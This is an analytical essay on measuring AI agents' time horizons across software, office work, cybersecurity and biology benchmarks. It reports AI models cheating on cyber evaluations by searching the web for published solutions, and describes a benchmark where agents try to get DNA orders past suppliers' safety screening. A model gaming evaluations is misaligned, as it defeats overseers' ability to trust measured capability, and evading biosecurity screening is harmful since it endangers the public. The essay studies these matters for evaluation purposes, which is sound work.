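2. Can one number for each agent and one for each task account for the results, or does the model need more?
3. Does the unit mean the same thing from task to task, does it capture what we want, and have we measured it well?
4. Does the unit predict which tasks agents find hard? (They call this *predictiveness*.)
5. Does the same step in the unit mean the same step in difficulty everywhere on the scale? (This is *comparability*.)

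They assume that the answers to the first three are yes and test the last two.

Predictiveness fails if agent B has a far longer horizon than agent A but does only slightly better, both on tasks as long as A's horizon and on tasks as long as B's. Nguyen and Fithian's rough standard is that human time should explain at least half of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite meets this standard overall but does badly on tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes. This weak range also makes comparability fail, because a tenfold longer horizon means a small gain at some task lengths and a large gain at others.

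The third question matters more when comparing across domains. One organisation timed people under one set of rules for METR's suite, but in another domain the people and the rules may change along with the tasks.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

In July 2025, METR examined time horizons on nine benchmarks from outside its own suite. Each had published scores for many frontier models and some basis for estimating how long the tasks take humans. The quality of these estimates varied. For a mathematics contest, a METR researcher drew on experience of sitting the exam to estimate how long test-takers should spend on each question. For OSWorld, which tests computer use, METR used the lengths of demonstrations and adjusted them for how often people succeeded.

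METR estimated both a horizon and a slope for benchmarks that had results for separate tasks or difficulty levels. Many benchmarks publish only a total score, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own suite.

The assumed slope can change the estimated horizon a great deal. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes a person one hour and an agent solves 90% of them. The agent's horizon is about 12.7 hours if the slope is 0.6, but only about 3.6 hours if it is 1.2. METR saw a similar effect on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. Using only the total scores, it greatly overestimated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini. On METR's own suite, where 0.6 is about right, estimates from total scores were usually within 25% of those from the full method.

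Science questions, contest mathematics and programming all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons on visual computer use were much shorter, possibly for reasons unrelated to how long the work takes a person. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failed examples it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR used a separate method for self-driving, where growth was slow.

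The similarity between the growth rates for computer use and software is less certain than it looks. METR had no task-level results for either of its computer-use benchmarks, so its estimate of the computer-use rate depends on an assumed slope. If the true slope were 0.3, the same rise in scores would mean horizons were doubling about twice as fast. In the model with two numbers for each domain, METR's comparison is good evidence that $a$ is higher for computer use but weak evidence that $b$ is the same.

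METR also excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models tested on it had slopes below 0.25, meaning that doubling the human time multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. Video understanding failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video.

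Video length seems to predict difficulty poorly even when only the relevant footage is counted. METR tested this with CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer the question. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for each doubling of that length, and the data were consistent with no fall at all. METR suspects that a question about a long video requires about as many steps as a question about a short one. Video length is also a poor measure of human time, because a person can skip ahead.

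The slope can also depend on the agent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict GPT-4 Turbo's failures quite well but those of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro only weakly, though this is based on few questions. So a slope measured with weak agents in a new domain may not hold for strong ones.

Even within software, a plausible proxy for human time can fail to predict difficulty for AI agents. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 would succeed, though price should roughly track the hours of work involved. METR wrote in January 2026 that it still did not know why. In the same note, it estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was only about two minutes.

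### A much flatter curve for office work

The largest study since then, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), covers ordinary jobs. It took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, used GPT-5 to write realistic examples of them, and gave each example to five of 41 language models. People with experience of the job then rated the answers, without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the work would take a person. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

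In Mertens and colleagues' data, human time only weakly predicted whether AI agents succeeded. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, compared with 1.08 when they fitted METR's data, which gives slopes of about 0.08 and 0.33 per doubling. The slope of 0.33 is well below METR's own average of 0.6, probably because Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to strong and weak models together. Most of the curves they fitted to single models on their own data were no steeper than the pooled curve. METR's slope threshold of 0.25 would very likely exclude these tasks.

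Calculating a horizon anyway shows why METR has such a rule. Mertens and colleagues' pooled curve crosses 50% at about 100 hours and 80% at less than three seconds. The result is also sensitive to the data. In April, with about 17,000 ratings instead of 60,000, Mertens and colleagues reported a slope of 0.31 per tenfold increase, and that curve crosses 50% at about 55 hours.

Growth rates have the same problem. The task length that frontier models could handle at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months between spring 2024 and autumn 2025, faster than METR's latest figure for software. Yet over the same period the models' success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year. Because the curve is so flat, that small rise lengthens the horizon a lot, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to report progress as the change in success rates.

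They also conclude that the relationship between human time and success does not carry over from one field to another. The slope was 0.29 per tenfold increase in human time for computer and mathematical jobs, but 0.06 for healthcare practitioners, which is not clearly different from zero. Chance would not readily explain that gap, but it could explain many of the others. For example, the slope for life, physical and social science was 0.24, and given the margins of error it could easily equal the one for computer jobs. In the April version, the statistically significant slopes ranged from 0.25 to 0.93. With more data, the range shrank to between 0.14 and 0.39, so much of the original variation between fields was probably noise.

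The curve is much flatter than METR's, which Mertens and colleagues think is due more to the nature of the tasks than to missing short tasks or mistaken time estimates. METR's tasks have definite right answers, while office work often has many acceptable ones. Missing short tasks can't be the main reason, because dropping the shortest tasks from METR's data only lowered its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Mistaken time estimates would flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference.

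The study's set-up may also play a part. Each prompt contained all the information needed, and the models answered in at most 700 words, with no files to open or software to run. If a job takes a person three days because they have to find documents and follow up with colleagues, most of that work disappears when the job is written up in a paragraph. The study is therefore better evidence that slopes can differ greatly between kinds of task than evidence of the slope agents would show if they did the same jobs from start to finish.

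### What a shallow slope says about long tasks

Zhao shows that we can't conclude that agents in a domain keep going well once they have started just because their success falls slowly with task length. The argument uses the *hazard*, which is the chance that an agent makes a fatal mistake in the next minute of work, given that it has made none so far.

In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord observed that a constant hazard explains METR's data well. Each agent then has a half-life, so if it succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks, it succeeds a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks. In later fits, success fell more slowly than this on long tasks, and Ord concluded that an agent's hazard declines as a task goes on.

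But a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. In the following invented example, one agent has a constant hazard on every task. In the first domain, all tasks have a half-life of 49 minutes. In the second, half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 1,000 minutes.

| Human time | Success when all tasks are alike | Success when tasks are mixed |
|---|---|---|
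| 10 minutes | 87% | 75% |
| 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 100 minutes | 24% | 47% |
| 1,000 minutes | under 0.001% | 25% |

The agent has the same 50% horizon in both domains, but its success rate falls much more slowly with human completion time in the second. The agent doesn't become more reliable as it works in either domain. On long tasks in the second domain, nearly all of its successes are on the easy kind of task.

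Zhao proves that a mixture of constant hazards can reproduce any curve of METR's form whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. GPT-5's curve meets that condition, with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It is also compatible with a hazard that rises during each task, so we can't tell from the curve alone whether GPT-5 becomes more or less error-prone as it works.

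Repeated runs of the same task also help here, but to learn about hazards from them, an analyst has to assume that the first hour of an eight-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested this kind of assumption with chains of small calculations. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. On another model, gpt-oss-20b, doubling the task from 48 steps to 96 lowered accuracy on the first 48 by about 32 percentage points. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

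A shallow slope in biology could therefore mean either that agents can sustain long biology projects or that the suite contains some long tasks that happen to be easy for them. An evaluator worried about a months-long weapons project needs to know which is true, but can't tell from the slope.

### When the human times are wrong

Measuring human time introduces its own errors. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, although doubling times stayed stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, and including failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would raise average times by about 25%, according to METR.

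Doubling times are stable because a constant error cancels out. If every recorded time is 2.3 times too long, every agent's horizon is also 2.3 times too long, so the ratio between any two horizons stays correct.

The error does not cancel if it affects only one domain. Suppose the recorded time of every biology task is $c$ times the true time, while the software times are right. Substituting the recorded time into the difficulty equation gives

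$$\text{difficulty} = (a - b\log_2 c) + b \log_2(t_{\text{recorded}})$$

with the task noise left out. The slope is unchanged, but $a$ appears to be lower by $b \log_2 c$. With $b = 0.6$ and $c = 2.3$, biology tasks seem easier than they are by 0.72 units of log-odds. An agent whose true horizon is one hour in both domains would appear to have a biology horizon of 2 hours 18 minutes. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that is more than four months of apparent progress.

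No amount of agent data can reveal such an error, because a real difference in $a$ would produce the same results. The only remedy is to time people the same way in both domains. In practice the conventions differ. For example, the recorded times for many hacking contests are those of the first team to solve each problem, whereas METR averages the times of the professionals who succeed.

An error that changes with task length is worse, because it alters $b$ and therefore the doubling time too. For example, METR's harder tasks may have gone to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for a typical professional, and horizons are growing faster than they appear to be. METR's note raises the related concern that a consistent error in the estimated times of its longer tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

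Even when human times are accurate, time horizons from different benchmarks may not be comparable. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted METR-style horizons to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. It advises readers to treat these horizons as summaries of that benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts for each model.

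### Working backwards from agents' results

Liu and colleagues' method, BRIDGE, predicts human times from agents' results, so it doesn't require timing people on each new benchmark. They fitted a line relating task difficulty to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and difficulty explained 81% of the variation in that logarithm. The difficulty estimates also needed little data. Liu and colleagues had results for only about half of all pairs of models and tasks, and deleting 70% of those results barely changed the ranking of tasks by difficulty.

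BRIDGE can't by itself show that horizons transfer, because it assumes that they do. If an evaluator applied METR's conversion function to a biology benchmark that nobody had timed, it would produce estimated human times and a horizon in hours. Those estimates would match the function by construction, however long the tasks would actually take a biologist.

Predictions of human time can be tested only where someone has recorded human times independently, as the organisers of the hacking contests in Cybench did. Most predictions for those tasks fell within a factor of two of the recorded times, but they explained only 45% of the variation. This combination suggests that the tasks did not differ much in length. If so, the result is better evidence on whether $a$ is similar in the two domains than on whether $b$ is.

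Asking a language model to guess the human times worked less well. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put the Cybench tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they take humans. If evaluators used such guesses for cyber tasks but measured times for software tasks, cyber horizons would be too long, as the equation above implies.

### From benchmark tasks to everyday work

METR expects benchmarks to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. In its 2025 comparison, METR said it did not know whether this gap is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. If it is a constant factor, the trend on a benchmark would still predict the trend in real work.

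SWE-bench Verified, which scores software fixes with automatic tests, provides some direct evidence on the size of the gap. In March 2026, METR reported that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the test-passing fixes written by recent agents. Suppose they rejected half of the passing fixes at every task length. Then an agent whose fixes always passed would produce acceptable work only half the time, and one whose fixes passed 90% of the time would do so 45% of the time. The second agent would have no 50% horizon by the maintainers' standard, however long its horizon on the tests. The real effect is probably milder, because maintainers presumably accept more of the short fixes, and agents might do better with feedback.

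Naam's estimates for work inside OpenAI and Google suggest a larger gap, with horizons 33 and 41 times shorter than METR's trend implies. If the slope is 0.6 in both settings, this gap is about three units of log-odds, nearly as large as the one between software and visual computer use in 2025.

But those are 80% horizons, which depend heavily on the slope. Halving the slope from 0.6 to 0.3 shrinks the 80% horizon from about a fifth of the 50% horizon to about a twenty-fifth. If company work has the shallower slope, which the results for office tasks make plausible, its 80% horizons would be a fifth as long as METR's even if the 50% horizons were equal. The remaining gap would then be a factor of seven or eight. Separating the effect of the slope from a difference in 50% horizons would require success rates on the companies' own tasks at several lengths, along with human times for those tasks.

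## Cyber horizons compared with software horizons

Three groups have measured time horizons in cybersecurity: Sean Peters, a software engineer, in 2025, and Lyptus Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2026. All three tested offensive work, meaning finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Cyber horizons have grown about as fast as software horizons. Their length relative to software horizons is much less clear, because the cyber estimates differ by up to a factor of ten.

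### A six-minute horizon in 2025

Peters applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks, using models released between 2019 and June 2025. The longest tasks came from hacking contests. The best models had a 50% horizon of about six minutes, a tenth of the one-hour horizon that METR had reported for software.

The gap between software and cyber horizons is wider for o3 alone. METR's one-hour software horizon comes from its March 2025 paper, published before OpenAI released o3. METR later measured o3's software horizon at 92 minutes, about 15 times the cyber horizon Peters found for the best models, which included o3.

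Some of this gap probably comes from the human times. Peters had contest records only for the 40 tasks from Cybench, where the recorded time is how long the fastest team in an international contest took to solve the problem, often with several people working at once. *Cybench* (2024) uses these times to make sure that its tasks span a wide range of difficulty, which only requires the times to put the tasks in roughly the right order. Peters then used Cybench tasks as reference points when estimating the times of other contest problems with an AI model's help, so any error would have carried over to those estimates. In a comment on the forum version of the study, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters agreed that the fast timings could be a significant reason for the low horizons.

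If ordinary professionals needed 15 times as long as the winning teams, the timings would explain the whole gap. METR found that its contractors took longer than the code's maintainers by about that factor, although the maintainers were faster because they knew the project.

Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the timings are not the whole explanation. Most of the human times that they predicted for Cybench tasks from METR's data fell within a factor of two of the first-solve times. If the winning teams had been 15 times as fast as METR's professionals, and agents found both kinds of work equally hard, the predictions should have been about 15 times too long. (Their exclusion of unsolved tasks would hide part of such an error.)

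Peters also allowed agents only 25 tool calls (single actions such as running a command) on each of the harder contest problems. The hardest problem had taken the first team 25 hours. Each model attempted each task once, and few tasks took longer than ten minutes, so a small number of lucky or unlucky runs could change the result.

### Lyptus Research and the same domain measured again

In a follow-up note, Peters and Jack Payne planned to fix several of these problems by paying a security expert for time estimates, running each model three to five times, and adding two benchmarks built on real software vulnerabilities. The 2026 study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, appears to be the result, since *Import AI 452* lists the study's benchmarks as Peters's five and the same two additions. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates for a set of 291 tasks.

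The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the main results. Horizons had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, had 50% horizons of 3.2 and 3.1 hours. Each agent had a token budget of two million per task. (A token is a short piece of text, and the budget caps how much an agent may read and write in one attempt.)

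Lyptus's trend of one doubling every 5.7 months, with a horizon of 3.2 hours in February 2026, implies a horizon of just under an hour in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. Peters had found six minutes. Both studies measured offensive cyber work and drew on many of the same benchmarks, yet their horizons for the same period differ nearly tenfold. The time estimates, the limits on agents and some of the tasks all changed between the studies, so we can't say how much each contributed. But the same kinds of differences could produce a tenfold gap between a cyber study and a software study, even if agents were equally good at both.

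### AISI's horizons

AISI, a UK government body that tests advanced models, has a private suite of self-contained cyber tasks. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses measured expert times for over a third of these tasks and expert estimates for the rest. Agents had a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. The paper focuses on 80% horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes.

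In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of Epoch's own cyber trend.

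The suite also had too few tasks that were hard enough for the two models. Only six take people eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did so for five, and for all six once AISI lifted the token cap. Estimating a horizon requires tasks that agents fail, and without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate horizons. METR reached a similar limit, and added its warning about measurements above 16 hours on the day it added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart.

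The longest tasks were apparently not the hardest. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which typically require ten years' experience, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. A month later, the model had a 100% success rate on the six longest tasks with a twentieth of that budget. AISI had received a stronger version by then, which may explain some of the difference.

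### Cyber ranges and the results since July

For longer work, AISI uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out an attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and the stronger version completed it in 6 of 10 in May. AISI did not calculate horizons from its ranges because it had only two at the time.

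Estimates of how long a range would take a human are also rough. In its posts, AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, whereas the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14 hours for a 32-step corporate range. If both describe the same range, the first estimate is more than 40% longer than the second. Counting steps doesn't solve the problem, because steps differ in length. The best run in that paper completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, but those steps accounted for only about 6 of the 14 hours.

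AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median solve took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours. These are the agents' own running times, which are shorter for the better agent, so they aren't time horizons. Success on a single range that the older model never solved also can't show how far the newer models' ability exceeds the range's difficulty.

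The security firm Irregular reports its newer results as success rates too. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on tests against real software and hardware:

| Difficulty label | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the hard challenges as on the easy ones. If the challenges labeled harder also took humans longer, the model's success rate would barely change with human time up to the elite level, and a time horizon would summarize its performance poorly.

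The newest cyber results show a large improvement but include no time horizon to compare with METR's November 2026 software update. The comparison in hours therefore ends around mid-2026.

### Growth rates

AISI made the most closely matched comparison of cyber and software horizons. It used METR's data to calculate a software doubling time at the same 80% success rate and over the same period as its own cyber estimate.

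| Estimate | Period | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, cyber | 2019 to mid-2025 | 50% | about 5 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | 2019 to early 2026 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, cyber | 2024 to early 2026 | 50% | 5.7 months |
| AISI, cyber | up to November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| AISI, cyber | late 2024 to February 2026 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, software | late 2024 onward, without Mythos Preview | 80% | 4.2 months |

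In the model with two numbers for each domain, doubling times of 4.7 months in cyber and 4.2 months in software imply that $b$, the difficulty added by each doubling of human time, is about 12% higher in cyber. This difference may be noise. When AISI left out one model at a time, its cyber estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, a range that includes the software figure.

The estimates that go back to 2019 are much less reliable. Peters and Lyptus both started from GPT-2, but Lyptus found growth only half as fast. The difference comes largely from the old models. Working back from six minutes at Peters's rate gives GPT-2 a horizon well under a tenth of a second, which is shorter than any task in the study, while Lyptus put it at 30 seconds.

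Token budgets are a more serious problem because they affect the recent trend. In mid-2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. For models released over the previous year, the cyber trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. Steepening the trend that much would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months, and cyber horizons would then be growing faster than METR's software horizons instead of slightly slower.

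AISI's data suggest why a token cap slows the trend. For each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed. In both domains, this number rose as a power of human time, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly 5 to 10 times as many tokens. With a fixed budget, agents run out of tokens on the longest tasks first. Success then falls more steeply with task length, which inflates the estimate of $b$, so each gain in ability adds less to the horizon.

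The cap also limits newer models more than older ones. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) found that models released in November 2025 kept improving at budgets where earlier models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. It is unclear whether METR's software trend would steepen in the same way. AISI notes that, based on METR's evidence, models may not keep improving at high budgets on every software task.

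Even so, the software trend gives a usable forecast of cyber growth over a year. Its doubling time of 4.2 months implies about sevenfold growth. If cyber horizons doubled every 5.7 months instead, they would grow about fourfold, and at 2.9 months about 17-fold. Either way, the forecast would be off by a factor of less than 2.5.

Similar growth is weaker evidence that one ability accounts for both sets of results. Peters attributes the similarity to shared causes, such as larger models and better training, which could improve two separate abilities at about the same rate. METR's suite also contains cyber tasks, so the two trends are not fully independent.

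### The same models in both domains

METR and the cyber studies have measured several of the same models. The table compares the 50% horizons of two of them:

| Model | Software horizon (METR) | Cyber horizon | Software ÷ cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | 1 hour 32 minutes | about 6 minutes (Peters) | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 3.2 hours (Lyptus) | about 3.8 |

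The cyber figures in the table come from two studies that disagree by a factor of nearly ten about the same period. The fall from 15 to 3.8 may therefore be entirely due to the change of study, rather than to cyber catching up quickly with software.

The ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 is also imprecise. It ranges from 1.7 to 21 across METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, without accounting for any error in the cyber figure.

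### How much of the gap the token budget could explain

Lyptus limited agents to two million tokens per task, whereas METR checks after its runs whether the model had enough tokens. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3-Codex's cyber horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours when its budget was raised to ten million tokens. If Claude Opus 4.6 gained as much, its cyber horizon would be about 10.8 hours, close to its software horizon of 12 hours.

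That jump may be too large. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, describes the test as a rerun of the model's failures. If so, the model got a second attempt at the tasks it had failed, while tasks it had passed by luck still counted as passes. If the two attempts were independent and the larger budget made no difference, the model would pass half of the tasks on which a single attempt succeeds 29% of the time. With a slope of 0.6, this alone would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.8, from 3.1 hours to about 8.6. The second attempt probably had a much smaller effect, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data.

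In AISI's comparison, raising the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million lengthened the 80% horizon at the mid-2026 frontier from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, because it is longer than the longest task in the suite as of May. The same increase lengthened another recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. On average, each doubling of the budget multiplied the horizon by about 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 1.7 in Lyptus's test. At AISI's rates, raising the budget from two million tokens to ten million would lengthen Claude Opus 4.6's cyber horizon to between 8 and 9 hours.

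The budget could therefore explain most of the gap for this model. We can't conclude the same about o3, because Peters limited tool calls instead of tokens and did not test a higher limit.

### Scaffolds, experts and tasks

Better scaffolds would probably lengthen cyber horizons too. METR tests each new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold that suits it, whereas AISI uses a simple scaffold and warns that this lowers success rates. None of the cyber studies isolates the effect. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of scaffold and model, partly because an agent can use a large token budget only if its scaffold helps it keep track of earlier work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) combined budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens with automatic summaries of earlier steps and up to 999 submissions per attempt. Agents probably do better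 when they can correct a wrong answer, so some of the apparent benefit of tokens may come from the extra submissions.

The choice of experts could raise or lower the ratio. If Lyptus's estimates were off by a factor of 2.3, the figure ErnestScribbler gives for systematic errors in METR's human times, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 would change from 3.8 to either 1.6 or 8.6. Even within METR's suite, an hour may represent different amounts of work, because the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted cyber tasks.

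Task selection also matters within cyber. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Models have also probably seen many public contest problems in training, which would make cyber horizons too long and hide part of a real gap with software.

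Cheating has the same effect if evaluators count it as success. Peters caught models searching the web for published solutions, and in July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR staff review suspicious runs and rescore them when necessary. If a cyber study is less strict, its horizons will look too close to METR's.

It isn't certain that agents are worse at cyber tasks than at software tasks of the same length. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best models' success rate on hour-long software tasks at just over 40%. Extrapolating from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes gives a success rate on hour-long cyber tasks of about 56% if the curve's slope is 0.6, or about 29% if it is 1.2. The cyber rate could therefore be higher or lower than the software rate. To find out whether agents are worse at cyber tasks, one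 team would have to run the same agents on both kinds of task, with the same budget, scaffold and rules for timing people.

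## What biology evaluations show and whether they can yield a horizon

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a time horizon for biology. The closest results are METR's for difficult science questions and Mertens and colleagues' for office work in the sciences, but neither separates biology from other sciences.

There is plenty of other evidence on AI and biology, but readers often pool results that measure different things. In knowledge tests, a model answers difficult questions. In agent tasks, it carries out biological work on a computer. Other studies measure people's performance, comparing novices who have AI help with novices who don't, either on computer-based problems or in a real laboratory. The agent tasks come closest to what a time horizon summarizes.

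### Knowledge tests

The best-known knowledge test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory methods and failed experiments. Each question lists several statements, and a correct answer selects all the true ones and no others. Experts scored 22%, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The best models now score more than twice that. SecureBio, the biosecurity group that works on the test, reports a score of about 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model also beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. On a text-only version of the virology test, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores of 52% for two other models and 21% for experts.

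These scores can't yield a time horizon because the questions hardly differ in length. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. If we treat that as the time a human needs and assume a slope of 0.6, METR's average for software, a score of 54% implies a 50% horizon of 18 to 36 minutes. By the same calculation, the experts' own horizon would be 3.5 to 7 minutes, even though we assumed the questions take them 15 to 30. The questions are hard because few people know the answers, and another hour of work might not help someone who doesn't.

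Item response theory can still rank models on such tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied it to tests of biological skills that could serve either research or misuse in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks thought to matter for real-world risk. This analysis helps track progress in biology, but it doesn't give a horizon in hours.

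### ABC-Bench and its expert hours

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight models as agents on three types of computer-based task. (This is a different team from the one behind BRIDGE.) Agents had to design DNA fragments that join into a longer sequence, get a DNA order past the checks that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences, and program a laboratory robot that handles liquids. Each agent attempted each type ten times. For comparison, the team recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit:

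| Task type | Experts' average | Range of agents' averages |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 |
| Getting past order screening | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

Every agent with a usable score beat the median expert. Agents did best on the fragment and robot tasks, for which published methods exist, and worst on the screening task, which calls for more creative reasoning about biology. The screening range in the table comes from only four models, because three of the eight refused every attempt and a fourth refused more than 90%.

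The biologists' times are a poor measure of how long a successful attempt takes, because most of the biologists must have worked until close to the five-hour limit for each task and still scored low. They worked for 175 hours in total. The team scored 34 submissions and discarded two incomplete ones, so the average was about 4.9 hours if the total covers all 36.

The benchmark has only three task types, a problem that more generous limits would not solve. Each type has up to ten variations, but these are small changes to the same task, so there are about three task families, compared with 79 in METR's suite.

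Suppose that families of the same length vary in difficulty with a standard deviation of 2 log-odds units, and that we already know the slope is 0.6. With three families, the 95% interval for a horizon extends by a factor of about 14 in either direction. With 79 families, the factor is about 1.7. In practice we would also have to estimate the slope, which is impossible if all three task types take about the same time. Agents that score close to 1.00 also produce too few failures, a problem AISI had in cybersecurity.

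The experts' times may also reflect programming more than biology. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues note that a biologist would normally design fragments with a dedicated tool or by hand, not by writing Python, and they found coding errors in several of the experts' submissions. If a biologist needs one hour with the usual tool and five hours in Python, using the Python time makes the task seem 2.3 doublings longer. Agents would then seem to have a longer biology horizon only because the biologists had to work in an unfamiliar way.

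The team also checked the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote programs for a liquid-handling robot, while a human assistant supplied photographs of the set-up and passed back any error messages. All three experiments assembled the DNA correctly. This shows that success on the computer can carry over to the bench when a robot does the handling, but three runs are too few to show how reliably. An agent with a true success rate of 37% would succeed three times in a row about one time in twenty.

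### The nearest thing to a biology horizon

A usable horizon needs many more tasks, with a wide range of lengths. Most scientific benchmarks consist of analyses that would take a person about an hour, according to *BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), a post announcing a benchmark with much longer tasks. The full paper, also titled *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, told them which methods to use, and asked them to reproduce the results. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 48% of the requested results closely enough to preserve their biological meaning.

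The benchmark measures length in the agents' running time, which averaged 6.8 hours per task, so it can't yield a horizon without separate data on how long the tasks take people. It also gives some reason to doubt that human time would predict difficulty well. Agents reproduced 30% of the results that were one step away from the raw data, 44% of those two steps away, and 24% of those further away. Dataset size seemed to matter more. Average scores were 0.10 on tasks with more than 100 gigabytes of data and at least 0.34 on smaller ones. A larger dataset takes a computer longer to process but doesn't necessarily mean more work for a biologist.

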